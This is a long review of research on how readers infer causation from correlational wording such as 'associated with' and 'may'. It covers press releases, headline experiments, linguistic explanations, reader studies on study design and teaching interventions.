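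Bratton and colleagues applied a similar measure to press releases from 2014 and 2015 but caution that the methods differed. Their study limited the number of releases from each institution and had two people code every text independently, whereas the 2011 study set no limit and used a second coder for only some texts.

In his thesis, Bratton argues that the readers' categories give a more valid measure of exaggeration because they are closer to what readers perceive. That is a good argument if the aim is to measure how much a press release adds to readers' impression of a finding, but it doesn't show that the impression is right. If a paper and its press release both report that coffee "is associated with" an illness, readers may conclude that coffee is probably harmful. There is no exaggeration by either count, because the press office added nothing, but the readers have gone beyond the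 evidence.

### Advice for headline writers

According to Fradera, style guides treat "may" as stronger than "might" or "could". Participants did not perceive this difference, so readers are unlikely to infer that the evidence is weaker when a writer chooses "might" over "may".

Whether "may" is acceptable at all for an observational study is more contentious. Sumner says press officers used to be told to write "is associated with" or "is correlated to", which made headlines cumbersome. He says "Cabbages cut cancer" works as a headline, but a version with "correlated with lower rates" does not. His team therefore began to recommend "might" or "may" as a compromise, reasoning that readers treat these words about the same as correlational phrases.

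In their 2019 trial, Adams and colleagues based their suggested wording on the readers' categories, so they reserved "can" and plain causal verbs for experiments. The Conversation's *How to make health news interesting without overselling the claims* describes the distinction between strong and weaker wording as meaningful to all readers, including those who have never heard of correlations or clinical trials. The headline experiments partly support this, because readers perceive "may cause" as weaker than "causes", but they did not test whether readers infer from the weaker wording that a study was observational.

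Other guidance sets different limits on causal wording. The *New England Journal of Medicine* does not allow causal language in observational studies, according to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of research on risk factors. On a strict reading, that would exclude "may increase", since "increase" is still a causal verb. Bratton cites advice from the UK's Academy of Medical Sciences that a press release should make clear whether researchers found a cause or only a correlation. "Cabbages may cut cancer" does not make this clear, because the same words could describe a small experiment. Style guides recommend "may" for research that demonstrates a cause in a small or unusual sample.

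Most readers seem to take "may" and "is associated with" as about equally causal. But readers who know the convention learn less from "may", because they can at least infer from "associated with" that researchers observed a pattern. The ratings do not capture this drawback of the compromise. A press officer who uses "may" in the headline can report the observed pattern in the first sentence of the release.

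Participants ranked "can" as stronger than every other qualified wording, even though "coffee can increase the risk" literally claims only that coffee does so in some circumstances. A writer might choose "can" out of caution, but "may" is a better choice in a headline about an observational study because it is just as short and makes the claim noticeably weaker to readers.

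## Why "associated with" is heard as "causes"

In the headline experiments, participants who read "associated with" rated how far one thing caused another at about 50 out of 100. The topics may have raised that score, because many people already have opinions about subjects such as breastfeeding. To find the effect of the wording alone, psychologists and linguists have used nonsense names instead of real topics.

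People routinely understand more than a sentence literally states. Someone who hears "some of the guests left" usually concludes that others stayed, although the sentence would also be true if everyone had left. Linguists call such an inferred message an implicature. A causal implicature is a causal claim that readers infer from a sentence that does not state it.

### Themaglin and Pneuben

Gershman and Ullman showed online participants in the United States statements such as "Themaglin is associated with Pneuben" and made them choose which was more likely, that Themaglin causes Pneuben or that Pneuben causes Themaglin. Other participants saw letters such as X and Y instead of names. Each version had about 100 participants, and the researchers shuffled the names and the answers so that people who habitually clicked the first option would not create a pattern in the results.

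Participants tended to read "X is associated with Y" as "Y causes X", which was an unexpected direction. They made Y the cause in 77% of answers about nonsense names and 62% of answers about letters. If "associated with" suggested nothing about causes, the answers should have split evenly.

In their next study, Gershman and Ullman added a few words common in health news, such as "a higher risk of", and the preference reversed.

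| Statement | First thing causes the second (nonsense names) | First thing causes the second (letters) |
|---|---|---|
| X is associated with Y (first study) | 23% | 38% |
| X is associated with a higher risk of Y | 87% | 84% |
| X is associated with a lower risk of Y | 94% | 87% |
| X is associated with a higher probability of Y | 88% | 86% |
| X is associated with a lower probability of Y | 89% | 82% |

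These participants also judged a plain statement of association. This time their answers split about evenly, without the backwards reading seen in the first study. Gershman and Ullman suspect that the statements about risk had made people wary, so they examined the plain one more carefully.

Both studies forced participants to pick a direction. In a third study, 100 new participants could also answer that a third factor caused both things and that the two were not directly related. For the statements about risk and probability, most participants still thought the first thing caused the second. For statements of plain association, a slim majority chose the third factor, while 47% chose one of the two causal directions, more often that the first thing caused the second.

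The 47% rate of causal answers is below the 67% that random clicking would produce, because two of the three available answers were causal. Participants were therefore leaning away from a direct cause when they read "associated with" alone. They also could not answer that the statement left the matter open, which is the correct response to a bare correlation. The evidence for a causal implicature is much stronger for "associated with an increased risk of" than for "associated with".

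### What a forced choice can measure

Gershman and Ullman defend the forced choice. Many people have learned to say that correlation does not imply causation, and they might have repeated this if they had been able to decline to choose, even if the sentence had suggested a causal claim to them. People who inferred no causal claim should have chosen arbitrarily.

But people can prefer one causal direction without believing either. Someone who doubts that coffee causes an illness may doubt even more that the illness causes coffee drinking, and will pick the first answer if those are the only two. The large percentages in the table show which causal story people found more natural, but not how many believed it.

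Gershman and Ullman also acknowledge that participants may have mistaken a difference in risk for a cause. In the invented survey of 2,000 people, coffee drinkers fell ill 1.9 times as often as abstainers, although smoking explained the whole gap. The ratio is smaller in the other direction. About 65% of the people who fell ill drank coffee, compared with 49% of those who stayed well, a ratio of 1.3. A participant who assumed that the cause is whichever factor raises the other's probability more would choose coffee, even though neither causes the other. Gershman and Ullman think participants are somewhat unlikely to have reasoned this way, since people reason well about causes in many other experiments, but their data can't exclude it.

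Another possibility is that participants read "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" as "doing X is associated with an increased risk of Y", which suggests that someone could change the risk by doing X or stopping. Gershman and Ullman reply that this would also be a causal implicature, because readers would be supplying an action the writer never mentioned. That is a fair answer if the aim is to predict what readers conclude, but it leaves the mechanism uncertain.

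### Real topics

Wording matters less when the topic is familiar. In *Causal language and statistics instruction*, Hill, Perrett and colleagues (2024) tested several hundred students at the start and end of an introductory statistics course in the United States. Each student read four invented findings in one of six randomly assigned wordings. For one about vaping and anxiety, they rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that vaping "made the students more anxious".

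The most sceptical wording reported a difference between the groups and added that anxious students might be more likely to take up vaping. It scored 54 on average at the start of the course and 59 at the end. "Vaping caused an increase in anxiety levels" scored about 7 points higher. "Vaping was associated with higher levels of anxiety" scored 3 or 4 points higher than the sceptical wording, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The wording mattered less than the topic, which changed scores by up to nearly 40 points.

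Hill and colleagues also suggest why "associated with an increased risk" sounds causal. "Increase" and "decrease" normally describe a change in the same person or thing over time, but an observational study often compares two groups of people whose members may not have changed. Hill and colleagues therefore prefer "higher" to "increased". Their results are too imprecise to show that students responded differently to the two words, and the word "higher" did not prevent a causal reading in Gershman and Ullman's experiments.

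Careful wording still has some effect. In the experiment by Isch and colleagues, whose abstract Marginal Revolution quotes, 1,105 people judged whether research abstracts provided causal evidence. Associational wording made them less likely to think so (β = −0.3, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.43 to −0.07).

A rater might compare an AI answer that uses "is associated with an increased risk" with one that uses "increases the risk". Even a rater who notices that the second is firmer may hear a causal claim in both. The second may then seem like a more confident version of the same claim rather than a different claim that needs different evidence, so the rater would have no reason to mark it down as wrong. This is a guess based on experiments that did not include raters.

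### The question a sentence seems to answer

A sign on lift doors at the University of Edinburgh recommends taking the stairs and adds that "active adults have greater cognitive function". The second statement describes only a correlation, which may exist because people with sharper minds choose to exercise more. Yet anyone who reads the sign understands that exercise is supposed to be good for the brain.

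Lassiter and Franke (2024), in *The rationality of inferring causation from correlational language*, explain how readers infer a causal claim from a correlational one. Linguists have long argued that people interpret a statement as the answer to some question, even when nobody has asked one. Suppose a writer tells readers to "take the stairs" and adds that exercise is associated with better thinking. Readers wonder why they should take the stairs, and the correlation answers that question only if exercise improves thinking. If better thinking led to exercise, the statement would still be true but would give them no reason to take the stairs. Readers who assume that the writer had a point can therefore infer both that the writer is implying a cause and which way it runs.

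"Themaglin is associated with Pneuben" comes without a recommendation, so readers have fewer clues about how to interpret it. Lassiter and Franke suggest that readers use its grammar as a clue. "The old judge took the bribe" sounds like an answer to "What did the old judge do?" rather than "Who took the bribe?", because English speakers usually begin with the thing they are talking about. "A is associated with B" likewise sounds like a statement about A. If readers suppose that it answers the question "What causes A?", they will take B to be the cause.

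Lassiter and Franke gave 203 people one statement each, with nonsense names in place of A and B. Of those who read "A is associated with B", 68% chose B as the cause, compared with 30% of those who read "A and B are associated". The two sentences have the same literal meaning, so the difference must come from their grammatical form.

The 68% also helps explain an inconsistency in the earlier work. Gershman and Ullman found the backwards reading in one study but not in the next, where participants judged several kinds of statement. Lassiter and Franke's participants saw only one statement, so no other statement could have made them wary, and the backwards reading returned. Gershman and Ullman also proposed that some people choose "Y causes X" to protest against having to name a cause. Such protesters should have been about as common among people who read "A and B are associated", but that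 group had the opposite preference.

Lassiter and Franke had predicted that the preference would vanish or weaken in this group, but 70% chose A as the cause. They suspect that a different habit of English explains the result. Speakers tend to name the cause before the effect in pairs joined by "and", as in "cause and effect".

Another prediction failed more clearly. If the topic of the sentence determines which question readers infer, then stating the topic explicitly should change their answers. Readers should choose B as the cause after "Speaking of A, it is associated with B" and A after "Speaking of B, A is associated with it". But they chose B more often in both cases (54% and 68%). Lassiter and Franke say that the phrase may not have marked the topic as they intended. That is possible, but it would mean the experiment didn't test the prediction.

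Knowing a little about the subject had a much larger effect than grammar. When a sentence described one of the two nonsense items as a drug, nearly 90% of participants chose the drug as the cause, whether it came first or second. Calling an item a disease had a weaker effect. Only 17% chose the disease as the cause when it came first, while people split about evenly when it came second. Lassiter and Franke reason that everyone knows drugs get into people because somebody takes them, so a speaker who mentions a drug is probably talking about its effects, whereas both the causes and effects of a disease are worth discussing.

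The word "risk" may work in the same way. It marks the second item as something that happens to people, so readers naturally ask what causes it. Lassiter and Franke did not test this, but it would explain why a few extra words reversed the answers in Gershman and Ullman's second study. It also suggests that the backwards reading of "X is associated with Y" seldom matters in the news, where readers already know which item could be the cause, as with coffee and cancer.

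In *Lexical Preferences, Causal Inference, and QUDs*, Goodwin and Hawkins reject the inferred question, which linguists call the "question under discussion" (QUD), as an explanation of the backwards reading. They point out that changing the topic has never reversed the preference, and that nobody has explained why readers should assume "What causes A?" rather than "What does A cause?". In their own experiments, participants preferred the second item as the cause whether they had to state the relationship using "causes" or "effect of". The strength of the preference varied with the linking phrase, but no phrase reversed it.

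Goodwin and Hawkins propose that people learn an expectation for each phrase from how others use it. Verbs can carry expectations about causes. Gershman and Ullman cite the sentence "The mother punished her daughter because she admitted her guilt", in which "she" seems to be the daughter. If "discovered" replaces "admitted", "she" seems to be the mother. Goodwin and Hawkins suggest that the cause may usually come after "associated with". A count of how the phrase is used in ordinary writing should be able to test this, but their experiments do not include one. Familiar examples such as "smoking is associated with cancer" put the cause first.

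This disagreement is about which direction people choose for words they have never seen before. The objections of Goodwin and Hawkins don't apply to the stairs sign, because its reader knows what exercise is and what the writer wants.

### Planting ralocrop

A choice between directions does not show that anyone would act on the result. In another pair of experiments, Lassiter and Franke therefore asked people to make a decision. Participants imagined that they were colonists in space who depended on a plant called xeliherb. They could grow xeliherb alone or also grow a second plant, ralocrop, which might improve the yield. Each participant read one of four reports from a science team:

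- a high yield of xeliherb is associated with the presence of ralocrop
- the same association, with the added remark that ralocrop only grows on particularly fertile ground
- the same association, with the added remark that there is no evidence that growing ralocrop causes a better yield
- a high yield followed whenever the colonists grew ralocrop as well

The last report describes an intervention, which is much better evidence of a cause than an association. Yet Lassiter and Franke found no credible difference between the two in how many people chose to grow both plants. The remark about fertile ground, which points to an obvious confounder, also made no credible difference.

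"No credible difference" is a weak result here because each experiment had only about 200 participants, or around 50 per report. In the first version, the data were compatible with odds of choosing both plants that were six times as high after the intervention report as after the association report, but also with somewhat lower odds. In the second version, which mentioned that growing ralocrop might have a cost, the upper limit was about two and a half times. The experiments therefore show only that any difference was too small for samples of this size to detect, not that people treat an association like an intervention.

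The most important comparison for causal implicature is between the report of a plain association and the report that there was no evidence of a cause. More people grew both plants after the plain association, but the difference was credible only in the version that mentioned a cost. Lassiter and Franke acknowledge that even this difference could have another explanation. Mentioning ralocrop may have made people think it was useful, and the reports may then have lowered that belief by different amounts. A group that heard about ralocrop but received no report would have helped settle this, but there was none.

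### Error or reasonable inference

Readers have some reason to hear "associated with" as "causes", because a correlation is evidence about causes, and ignoring that evidence would also be a mistake. According to the common cause principle, which Lassiter and Franke take from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, every correlation that is not an accident comes from some causal relation. Either one thing causes the other or a confounder influences both.

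So when readers learn of a correlation, they should think it less likely that the two things are unconnected and more likely that some kind of causal relation exists. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The new probability of each explanation is its prior probability times the probability that the correlation would appear if that explanation were true, divided by the sum of these products for all the explanations. The probabilities below are invented.

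| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of seeing the correlation | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.38 |
| Y causes X | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Something else causes both | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0.47 |
| No link | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.475, so the probability that X causes Y rises from 0.20 to 0.180 ÷ 0.475, or about 0.38. A reader would be right to become nearly twice as confident in the causal claim but wrong to accept it, because it is still more likely to be false than true, and a common cause is more likely.

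A forced choice between the two directions is weak evidence of error. With the same numbers, "X causes Y" is now four times as probable as "Y causes X", so a perfect reasoner who had to pick one would always pick the first. If a third factor were also an option, the same reasoner would choose that. Most of Gershman and Ullman's participants did not choose the third factor when they read about risks, which looks more like a mistake. But nobody can say what probabilities people should start with for Themaglin and Pneuben.

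With real topics, the prior probabilities matter a great deal. If X causing Y had a prior probability of 0.05 and a common cause had one of 0.40, the same correlation would raise the probability that X causes Y to only 0.09. If the two priors were swapped, it would rise to 0.76. Readers of "X is associated with Y" can therefore be justified in anything from continued doubt to fairly confident belief, depending on what they already have good reason to think.

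In some fields, readers should strongly doubt that a correlation is causal. *Correlational estimates of language effects are biased and directionally unpredictable* compares correlations with experiments on headlines, using 7,797 experiments from the website Upworthy and 153,787 from 398 news outlets. The correlations were often a poor guide even to whether an effect was positive or negative. A reader who knew this would start by assuming that confounding is likely.

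Readers learn of a correlation from someone who chose to mention it, which the calculation so far leaves out. Suppose that a person would cite the correlation 60% of the time if X caused Y, and 20% of the time otherwise. The probability that X causes Y then rises again, from 0.38 to about 0.65. The stairs sign example relies on the same reasoning. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) presents a similar model for sentences of the form "if A, then C". Speakers tend to believe such a sentence because A and C depend on each other, so a listener can infer a dependence that the speaker didn't state. In *The pragmatics of communicating causal information*, Franke (2025) describes a model in which listeners weigh alternative causal explanations for a speaker's words, and finds it curious that linguists have studied the problem so little.

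The second rise is justified only if the speaker knows more than the correlation. Whoever wrote the stairs sign could have drawn on trials of exercise. A journalist reporting a single observational study usually has no other evidence, and would report the same association whether or not it was causal. The journalist's choice to mention the correlation then adds no evidence of causation, so the reader should stay at 0.38.

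The phrase "associated with" should suggest an unproven cause only if the scientist was free to write "causes". A scientist with that freedom who knew that coffee caused an illness would use the stronger word, just as a person who knew that all the guests had left would say "all" rather than "some". But most journals used to forbid "causes" in observational studies, although Feeney and colleagues note that this is changing. A reader who suspects that "associated with" is a polite way of writing "causes" will therefore sometimes be right about what the researchers think, though the researchers may be wrong.

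Lassiter and Franke favour the view that these inferences are a reasonable part of understanding language, but with varying confidence. In their conclusion they call it "appropriate" for listeners to draw rich causal inferences from correlational statements, but in their abstract they call such inferences only "possibly rationalizable". The weaker phrase suits their evidence better, given the failed prediction about topics and the single credible result about planting. They also accept that no experiment of this kind can rule out a cognitive bias, since a theory of biases can be adjusted to fit almost any pattern.

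Readers may not be reasoning about the speaker deliberately. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss sentences such as "girls are as good as boys" at some skill, which literally state equality but lead people to draw unequal conclusions about the two groups. When researchers ask directly, people rate such sentences as fairly even-handed, so they seem not to notice what they have inferred. If "associated with" works like this, readers might have trouble resisting the causal message because they would not know they had added it.

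Even acting on a correlation is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose that growing ralocrop uses one unit of food and adds four if it improves the harvest. Planting it is worthwhile if the chance that it works is above one in four. A colonist who puts that chance at 0.20 should leave it out, but one who has raised the estimate to 0.38 after hearing about the association should plant it, while still thinking that it probably does nothing. A reader who gives up coffee after seeing a headline may be making the same kind of bet.

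## Whether readers notice what kind of study was done

The article under a headline may explain whether the researchers ran an experiment or only surveyed people about their habits. Readers who notice this could correct for a badly worded headline by inferring causation more readily from "linked" after an experiment and being more skeptical of "causes" after a survey.

### The same result from a survey and an experiment

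Bleske-Rechek, Morrison and Heidtke (2015), in *Causal Inference from Descriptions of Experimental and Non-Experimental Research*, tested whether people draw weaker conclusions when a study is not an experiment. In each of their three experiments, participants read one of four versions of a short study description. Two versions described an experiment and two did not. The versions also differed in whether more of one variable went with more or less of the other. According to PsyPost's *Correlation vs causation*, the topics were video games and aggression, self-esteem and academic performance, and pornography and marital satisfaction.

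Participants then selected the conclusions they thought followed from the findings. For the video game study, the options included a causal claim ("Video games cause more aggression"), its reverse, and the correlational statement that boys who play more tend to be more aggressive.

Participants drew causal conclusions from the non-experimental versions as often as from the experiments. Across the three topics, 63% of people did so when there had been no experiment. The researchers recruited people in restaurants, so the result is not limited to students.

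Readers who ignore a study's design make mistakes in both directions. If the rate was also about 63% for the experiments, more than a third of the people who read about one did not draw the causal conclusion that random assignment justified.

Giving participants a list of ready-made conclusions may have raised both rates, because people can tick a causal claim they would never have thought of themselves. But this would not explain why the two rates were the same. Participants also weren't ticking at random, since they chose causal claims more often when the claims fitted common sense.

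### Three ways to go wrong

Readers who draw the same conclusion from a survey and an experiment may be making any of three mistakes:

- They may not notice the design. The words "researchers surveyed 450 students" are easy to skim as background detail.
- They may notice the design but not know what it implies. For example, they may think that a large survey shows a cause more convincingly than a small experiment does.
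- They may know that a survey cannot establish a cause but not apply this to the study in front of them. A student could answer an exam question about confounders correctly, then read that students who listen to music get better marks and put some music on.

Bleske-Rechek and colleagues' result is compatible with all three. One way to tell them apart would be to ask each reader whether people were assigned to groups at random, which kinds of study can show a cause, and what this study showed. Most of the available evidence is less direct and comes from studies in which researchers told readers about the design or taught them what it meant, then measured how much their conclusions changed.

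Steffens and colleagues (2014) gave college students health reports and asked whether claims such as "School lunches cause childhood obesity" were appropriate. Every report explained that random assignment rules out alternative explanations and stated whether that study's procedure could rule them out. The students rejected causal claims more often when the study was correlational than when it was an experiment.

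So readers can take a study's design into account when someone tells them both what it was and what it implies. Adams and colleagues found in their trial of press releases that news stories rarely do this. Raters who compare AI answers may be in a similar position. If an answer leaves out the design, they cannot notice it, even if they understand how a survey differs from an experiment.

### Why the wording does not reveal the design

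Readers cannot reliably tell from the wording whether a study was an experiment, because scientists also use causal language such as "causes" when it was not. Bleske-Rechek, Maly and Gunseor (2017), in *Do Researchers Practice What They Preach?*, suspected that psychologists do this in their own journals. Isch, Dörr and colleagues have since shown how common the problem is across the social sciences by counting causal language in 194,631 cross-sectional articles.

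The overall figure of 46% covers a period in which the rate rose steeply. According to Silicon Canals, about 20% of articles had causal language in the title or abstract each year between 1980 and 2000, but more than 60% did by 2024. That year, the rate was 84% in business research, 55% in psychology and 46% in sociology.

Readers cannot avoid the problem by sticking to prestigious journals. Causal language appeared in 54% of abstracts in journals above the median rank, compared with 43% in journals below it and 43% in 20 elite journals. Reading the whole paper may not help either. Isch and colleagues compared the abstracts and full texts of 100 articles. All 25 articles with an unhedged causal claim in the title or abstract also made one in the text, and so did 11 of the 25 with purely descriptive abstracts.

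The counting was done by a program. The Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* points out that people could not have read so many articles without the help of language models. Isch and colleagues trained the program on labels from GPT-4o, after comparing those labels with expert coders' judgements. The labels missed some causal language, so the count is probably slightly low.

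An error in the other direction is also possible. Two of the researchers checked a sample from prestigious journals by hand and found that only 68% of the articles were strictly cross-sectional, so some of the others may have had better evidence for their causal claims. Neither error would explain the threefold rise unless it changed a great deal over time.

### Telling readers about the design

Isch and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,105 US adults who had at least a bachelor's degree. Each person read one of 28 real abstracts from leading journals, with a different version for each of four groups, and then summarised in their own words what the study showed. A program sorted the summaries into causal and non-causal.

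| Version of the abstract | Readers | Causal summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 216 | 71% |
| Original plus a note about the design | 229 | 64% |
| Original plus the note and feedback labelled "AI" about problems of interpretation | 202 | 59% |
| Rewritten in associational wording | 240 | 50% |

The note said that the study was cross-sectional and could not establish causation on its own. It reduced agreement when Isch and colleagues asked readers directly whether the study provided causal evidence (β = −0.4, 95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.19, in the abstract on Marginal Revolution). The rewritten abstract had a similar effect, and the two intervals overlap too much to show which worked better.

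Even so, the average answer in every group was on the "agree" side of the seven-point scale. Some of these readers probably failed to apply what they had just read. Others may have trusted the scientists who wrote the abstract more than a short note attached to it. The question was also ambiguous. Mild agreement is reasonable for someone who takes "causal evidence" to mean some support for a cause, which a correlation provides.

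The summaries are harder to interpret. Silicon Canals concludes that the note changed people's judgement but not the sentence they then wrote. The fall from 71% to 64% with the note was not statistically significant, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a 2-point rise to a 16-point fall, so the note may well have had a useful effect. The "AI" feedback did produce a statistically significant fall, but to a rate only 5 points lower than with the note alone.

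A causal summary also does not prove that its writer believed the claim. People who summarise an abstract that contains the word "increases" may simply repeat it. The rewritten abstracts are better evidence because they contained no causal wording, yet half of their readers still wrote a causal summary. These readers supplied the cause themselves, much as Gershman and Ullman's participants did with nonsense names.

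Isch and colleagues also asked participants whether changing the supposed cause would change the outcome. This question measures beliefs about the world rather than about the study. The note, the feedback and the rewriting each made no significant difference to the answers. *Narrative License* says that design labels and associational wording weakened people's tendency to believe that findings were causal, which is true of answers to the direct question but not to this one.

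A fifth group of 218 people helps explain why. They reported their beliefs before and after reading an abstract, which changed those beliefs only slightly. If a causal abstract barely affects what people believe about a topic, a note about the study's design has only a small effect to reverse.

Isch and colleagues had classed all the studies behind the abstracts as cross-sectional, so the experiment cannot show whether readers treat such studies differently from experimental ones. It does show that many educated readers still describe a causal finding after being told that the design cannot establish one.

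### Students who know the rule

Perrin (2024), in *Numerate People Benefit More from Regular Science Reporting*, takes the term "causal theory error" from Seifert and colleagues (2022), who use it for making a causal claim from correlational evidence. Seifert and colleagues studied 97 psychology students in the third or fourth year of a US degree. The students had already taken a statistics course and were enrolled in a research methods course, but had not yet reached its classes on correlational and experimental studies.

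In each of three weekly sessions, the students read a news story of 100 to 150 words. One described a survey of 450 students in which those who listened to music while studying had higher test scores. The story ended with the researchers' conclusion that students who want to do well should listen to music while they study.

The students rated the study's quality and how well it supported the claim, each from 1 to 5. They also wrote a critique, which earned one point for each of four objections it raised: that the study was only correlational, that it was not an experiment, that something else could explain the result, and that a causal claim would need further studies.

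In a separate task, they saw a headline such as "Smiling increases longevity" and drew diagrams of how the two things might be related. They could earn a point for each of four kinds of diagram: a direct cause, a reversed cause, a common cause and a longer chain of causes.

The students began the second session with a ten-minute worksheet about a real case. A study had found that 84% of workers in the best-paid jobs had taken an advanced algebra course at school, and 20 US states had responded by making the course compulsory. The worksheet had questions about what else might explain the link, such as whether people who took the course already differed from those who didn't. It also showed diagrams of the possible explanations and described the error of inferring cause from correlation.

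| | Before the worksheet | Just after it | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the study as supporting the claim | 48% | About the same | 37% |
| Average number of objections (out of 4) | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
| Average number of kinds of diagram (out of 4) | 1.68 | 2.44 | 2.40 |

Almost half of these students initially rated a correlational study as support for a causal claim, but probably fewer misunderstood the study than the ratings suggest. One student rated the support at 4 out of 5 and then wrote that "as a correlation study, it can't determine cause". Seifert and colleagues suggest that students may have rated whether the finding was consistent with the claim, which it was, rather than whether it ruled out other explanations.

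The worksheet answers are better evidence that people can understand a point without applying it. At the start, 66% of the students found the algebra study convincing and 63% thought the states had made a good decision. By the end, more than three-quarters accepted a diagram in which some third factor explained both the algebra and the good jobs, both among students who had first accepted the causal claim and among those who had rejected it. They could recognise a confounder once someone suggested one, but many had not looked for one unprompted.

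The worksheet seems to have helped, most clearly with the diagrams. Before it, 34% of students drew only one kind of relationship, and afterwards none did. The written critiques improved slightly, by about a third of an objection per student. Because the worksheet combined questions, an explanation and diagrams, the study cannot show which of them helped.

It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from the worksheet, because no comparison group went without it. Students may improve anyway at a task they repeat three times while taking a course on research methods. Only 40% of the class attended all three sessions. The most important gap is that none of the stories described an experiment. Seifert and colleagues acknowledge that students who had become more critical of every study would have scored just as well as those who had learned to tell a survey from an experiment.

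A longer course may do more. Mueller and Coon (2013) spent a term teaching introductory psychology students how to interpret correlational findings, and the students' error rate fell from 28% to 7%, though this study also had no comparison group. These beginners started with a lower error rate than the advanced students, 48% of whom rated a correlational study as support for a causal claim. This is probably because the two studies measured the error differently, not because the beginners were better at reasoning about causes, which is a reason to be cautious about any single figure for how often people make the error.

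### Who makes the mistake less often

A university degree seems to make readers only slightly less likely to accept unsupported causal claims. *Correlation or causation?* (Busch, 2026) describes an experiment at Arizona State University on the painkiller Tylenol and autism. People agreed at similar rates whether the statement used "increases risk", "causes" or "a mere link", except that participants with a college degree were less likely to agree with "causes". This suggests that graduates are more wary of a strong verb, but the statements did not describe a study, so the result does not show that graduates pay more attention to study design. All the participants in the experiment by Isch and colleagues had degrees, yet half of those who read a carefully worded abstract still summarised it as causal.

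Perrin tested more specific skills in two groups of US undergraduates. In the first study, 200 students read excerpts from four news articles about correlational findings, such as a link between watching television and dementia. They rated from 1 to 6 how much they agreed that, according to the article, watching a lot of TV causes dementia. They also took tests of numeracy (skill with numbers and probabilities) and scientific reasoning (how well people evaluate the quality of scientific findings).

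Students who were better at scientific reasoning agreed less with the causal statements (r = −0.28). Numeracy was not detectably correlated with agreement (r = −0.08). Perrin argues that numeracy helps indirectly, because numerate people tend to be better at scientific reasoning, but a student one standard deviation above another in numeracy would score only an estimated 0.06 standard deviations lower on causal misreading.

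Even the link with scientific reasoning is modest. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.28 means that about 41% of students in the better half at scientific reasoning would still misread the articles more than the typical student, compared with 59% in the worse half. An AI company that chose its raters with a test of scientific reasoning would probably still hire many people who make the mistake.

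In the second study, 342 students marked the causal statements for two of the articles true or false and reported how confident they were. Perrin combined their answers and confidence ratings into a measure of overconfidence, on which a student who was 90% sure of a wrong answer scored 0.9. Its correlation with scientific reasoning was again −0.28, and its correlation with numeracy was −0.12.

Perrin interprets these correlations as evidence that scientific reasoning protects people from error. She may be right, but her studies are also observational. In the first study, 67% of participants failed one of two attention checks. Carelessness could be a confounder, because it could both lower students' scores on the reasoning test and make them misread the articles more often.

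There is also a problem with the statements, which were about what was true "according to the article". One article had appeared under the headline "Vitamin D Deficiency Increases Risk of Severe or Fatal COVID-19", which is a plain causal claim. A student who answered "true" after reading an excerpt with similar wording would have reported it correctly, and any mistake would have been in trusting the journalist.

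Students who misread the articles more were also more willing to act on them, for example by watching less television or recommending this to friends (r = 0.38 in the first study). Perrin used the students' numeracy scores to project their answers onto the American adult population, and estimates that 40% of adults would misread articles like the one about television and 52% articles like the one about vitamin D. The true shares could be quite different, because numeracy was only weakly related to misreading among the students.

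## Explanations, prior beliefs and graphs that strengthen a causal reading

Perrin expected more adults to misread articles like the one about vitamin D than articles like the one about television. Both articles reported correlations, so the type of evidence cannot explain the difference. To find out what makes people readier to infer a cause, other researchers added an explanation to a finding, changed its topic, or turned its numbers into a graph.

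### One sentence about carcinogens

In *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer*, Myint, Leek and Jager (2018) tested the effect of an explanation in an online data analysis course. Students had learned to classify analyses by their goal. An "inferential" analysis describes an association in a wider population, while a "causal" one aims to find out how changing one thing affects another on average.

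A quiz then described a random sample of people in which smoking and lung cancer were strongly related, and a claim that smoking "is related to" lung cancer in the larger population. The correct answer was "inferential". About half the students, chosen at random, also read the researchers' proposed reason, that cigarette smoke contains known carcinogens such as arsenic and benzene, which make lung cells cancerous. This explanation added no data on the people in the sample.

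In January 2013, 20,257 students answered the question. The course website could show only four possible answers, so different students chose from different sets. Among the 5,088 who could choose "inferential", "causal", "predictive" or "mechanistic", 31.8% of those who read the explanation called the analysis causal, compared with 16.6% of those without it, a difference of 15.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.8 to 17.5). The difference was about the same in the two other sets that included "causal" (14.5 and 15.8 points). When the course ran again that October, 1,762 students answered, and the differences ranged from 14.3 to 19.9 points.

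The main limitation is the topic, because smoking does cause lung cancer. Myint and colleagues think that many students judged the claim by its plausibility rather than by the study, and that the explanation would probably have had a smaller effect with another example. Knowledge about smoking alone cannot explain the difference, since random assignment made it about equal in both groups. But the extra sentence may have worked by reminding students of what they already believed, and readers of a study on yoga and anxiety would have fewer such beliefs to recall.

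But most people can think of the carcinogens in smoke on their own, so an explanation might have more effect on a topic where they can't think of one. Myint and colleagues call for experiments on more topics, with explanations that range from convincing to far-fetched.

The students classified an analysis by its goal and did not say whether they believed that smoking causes cancer. The added sentence is itself a causal claim, so a student could reasonably take it as a sign that the researchers were looking for a cause. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an explanation changes how people describe a study, but weaker evidence that it changes what they believe. The effect on descriptions could still be widespread, because almost every scientific paper suggests reasons for its findings.

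### What readers already believe

People often have opinions about whether one thing causes another before they see any data. Wang, Borland and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, asked 92 people how much an increase in one thing would cause an increase in another, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). For ice cream sales and shark attacks, 86 answered 1. For alcohol consumption and liver disorders, 85 answered 4 or 5. When the two things were called only "variable A" and "variable B", the answers spread across the scale.

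Another 229 people answered the same questions about 56 pairs, this time with a chart of invented data for each. The charts showed anything from no association to a very strong one. Ratings rose with the strength of the association, as they should if people treat data as evidence. Ratings were also higher for pairs that the first group had thought were more causal.

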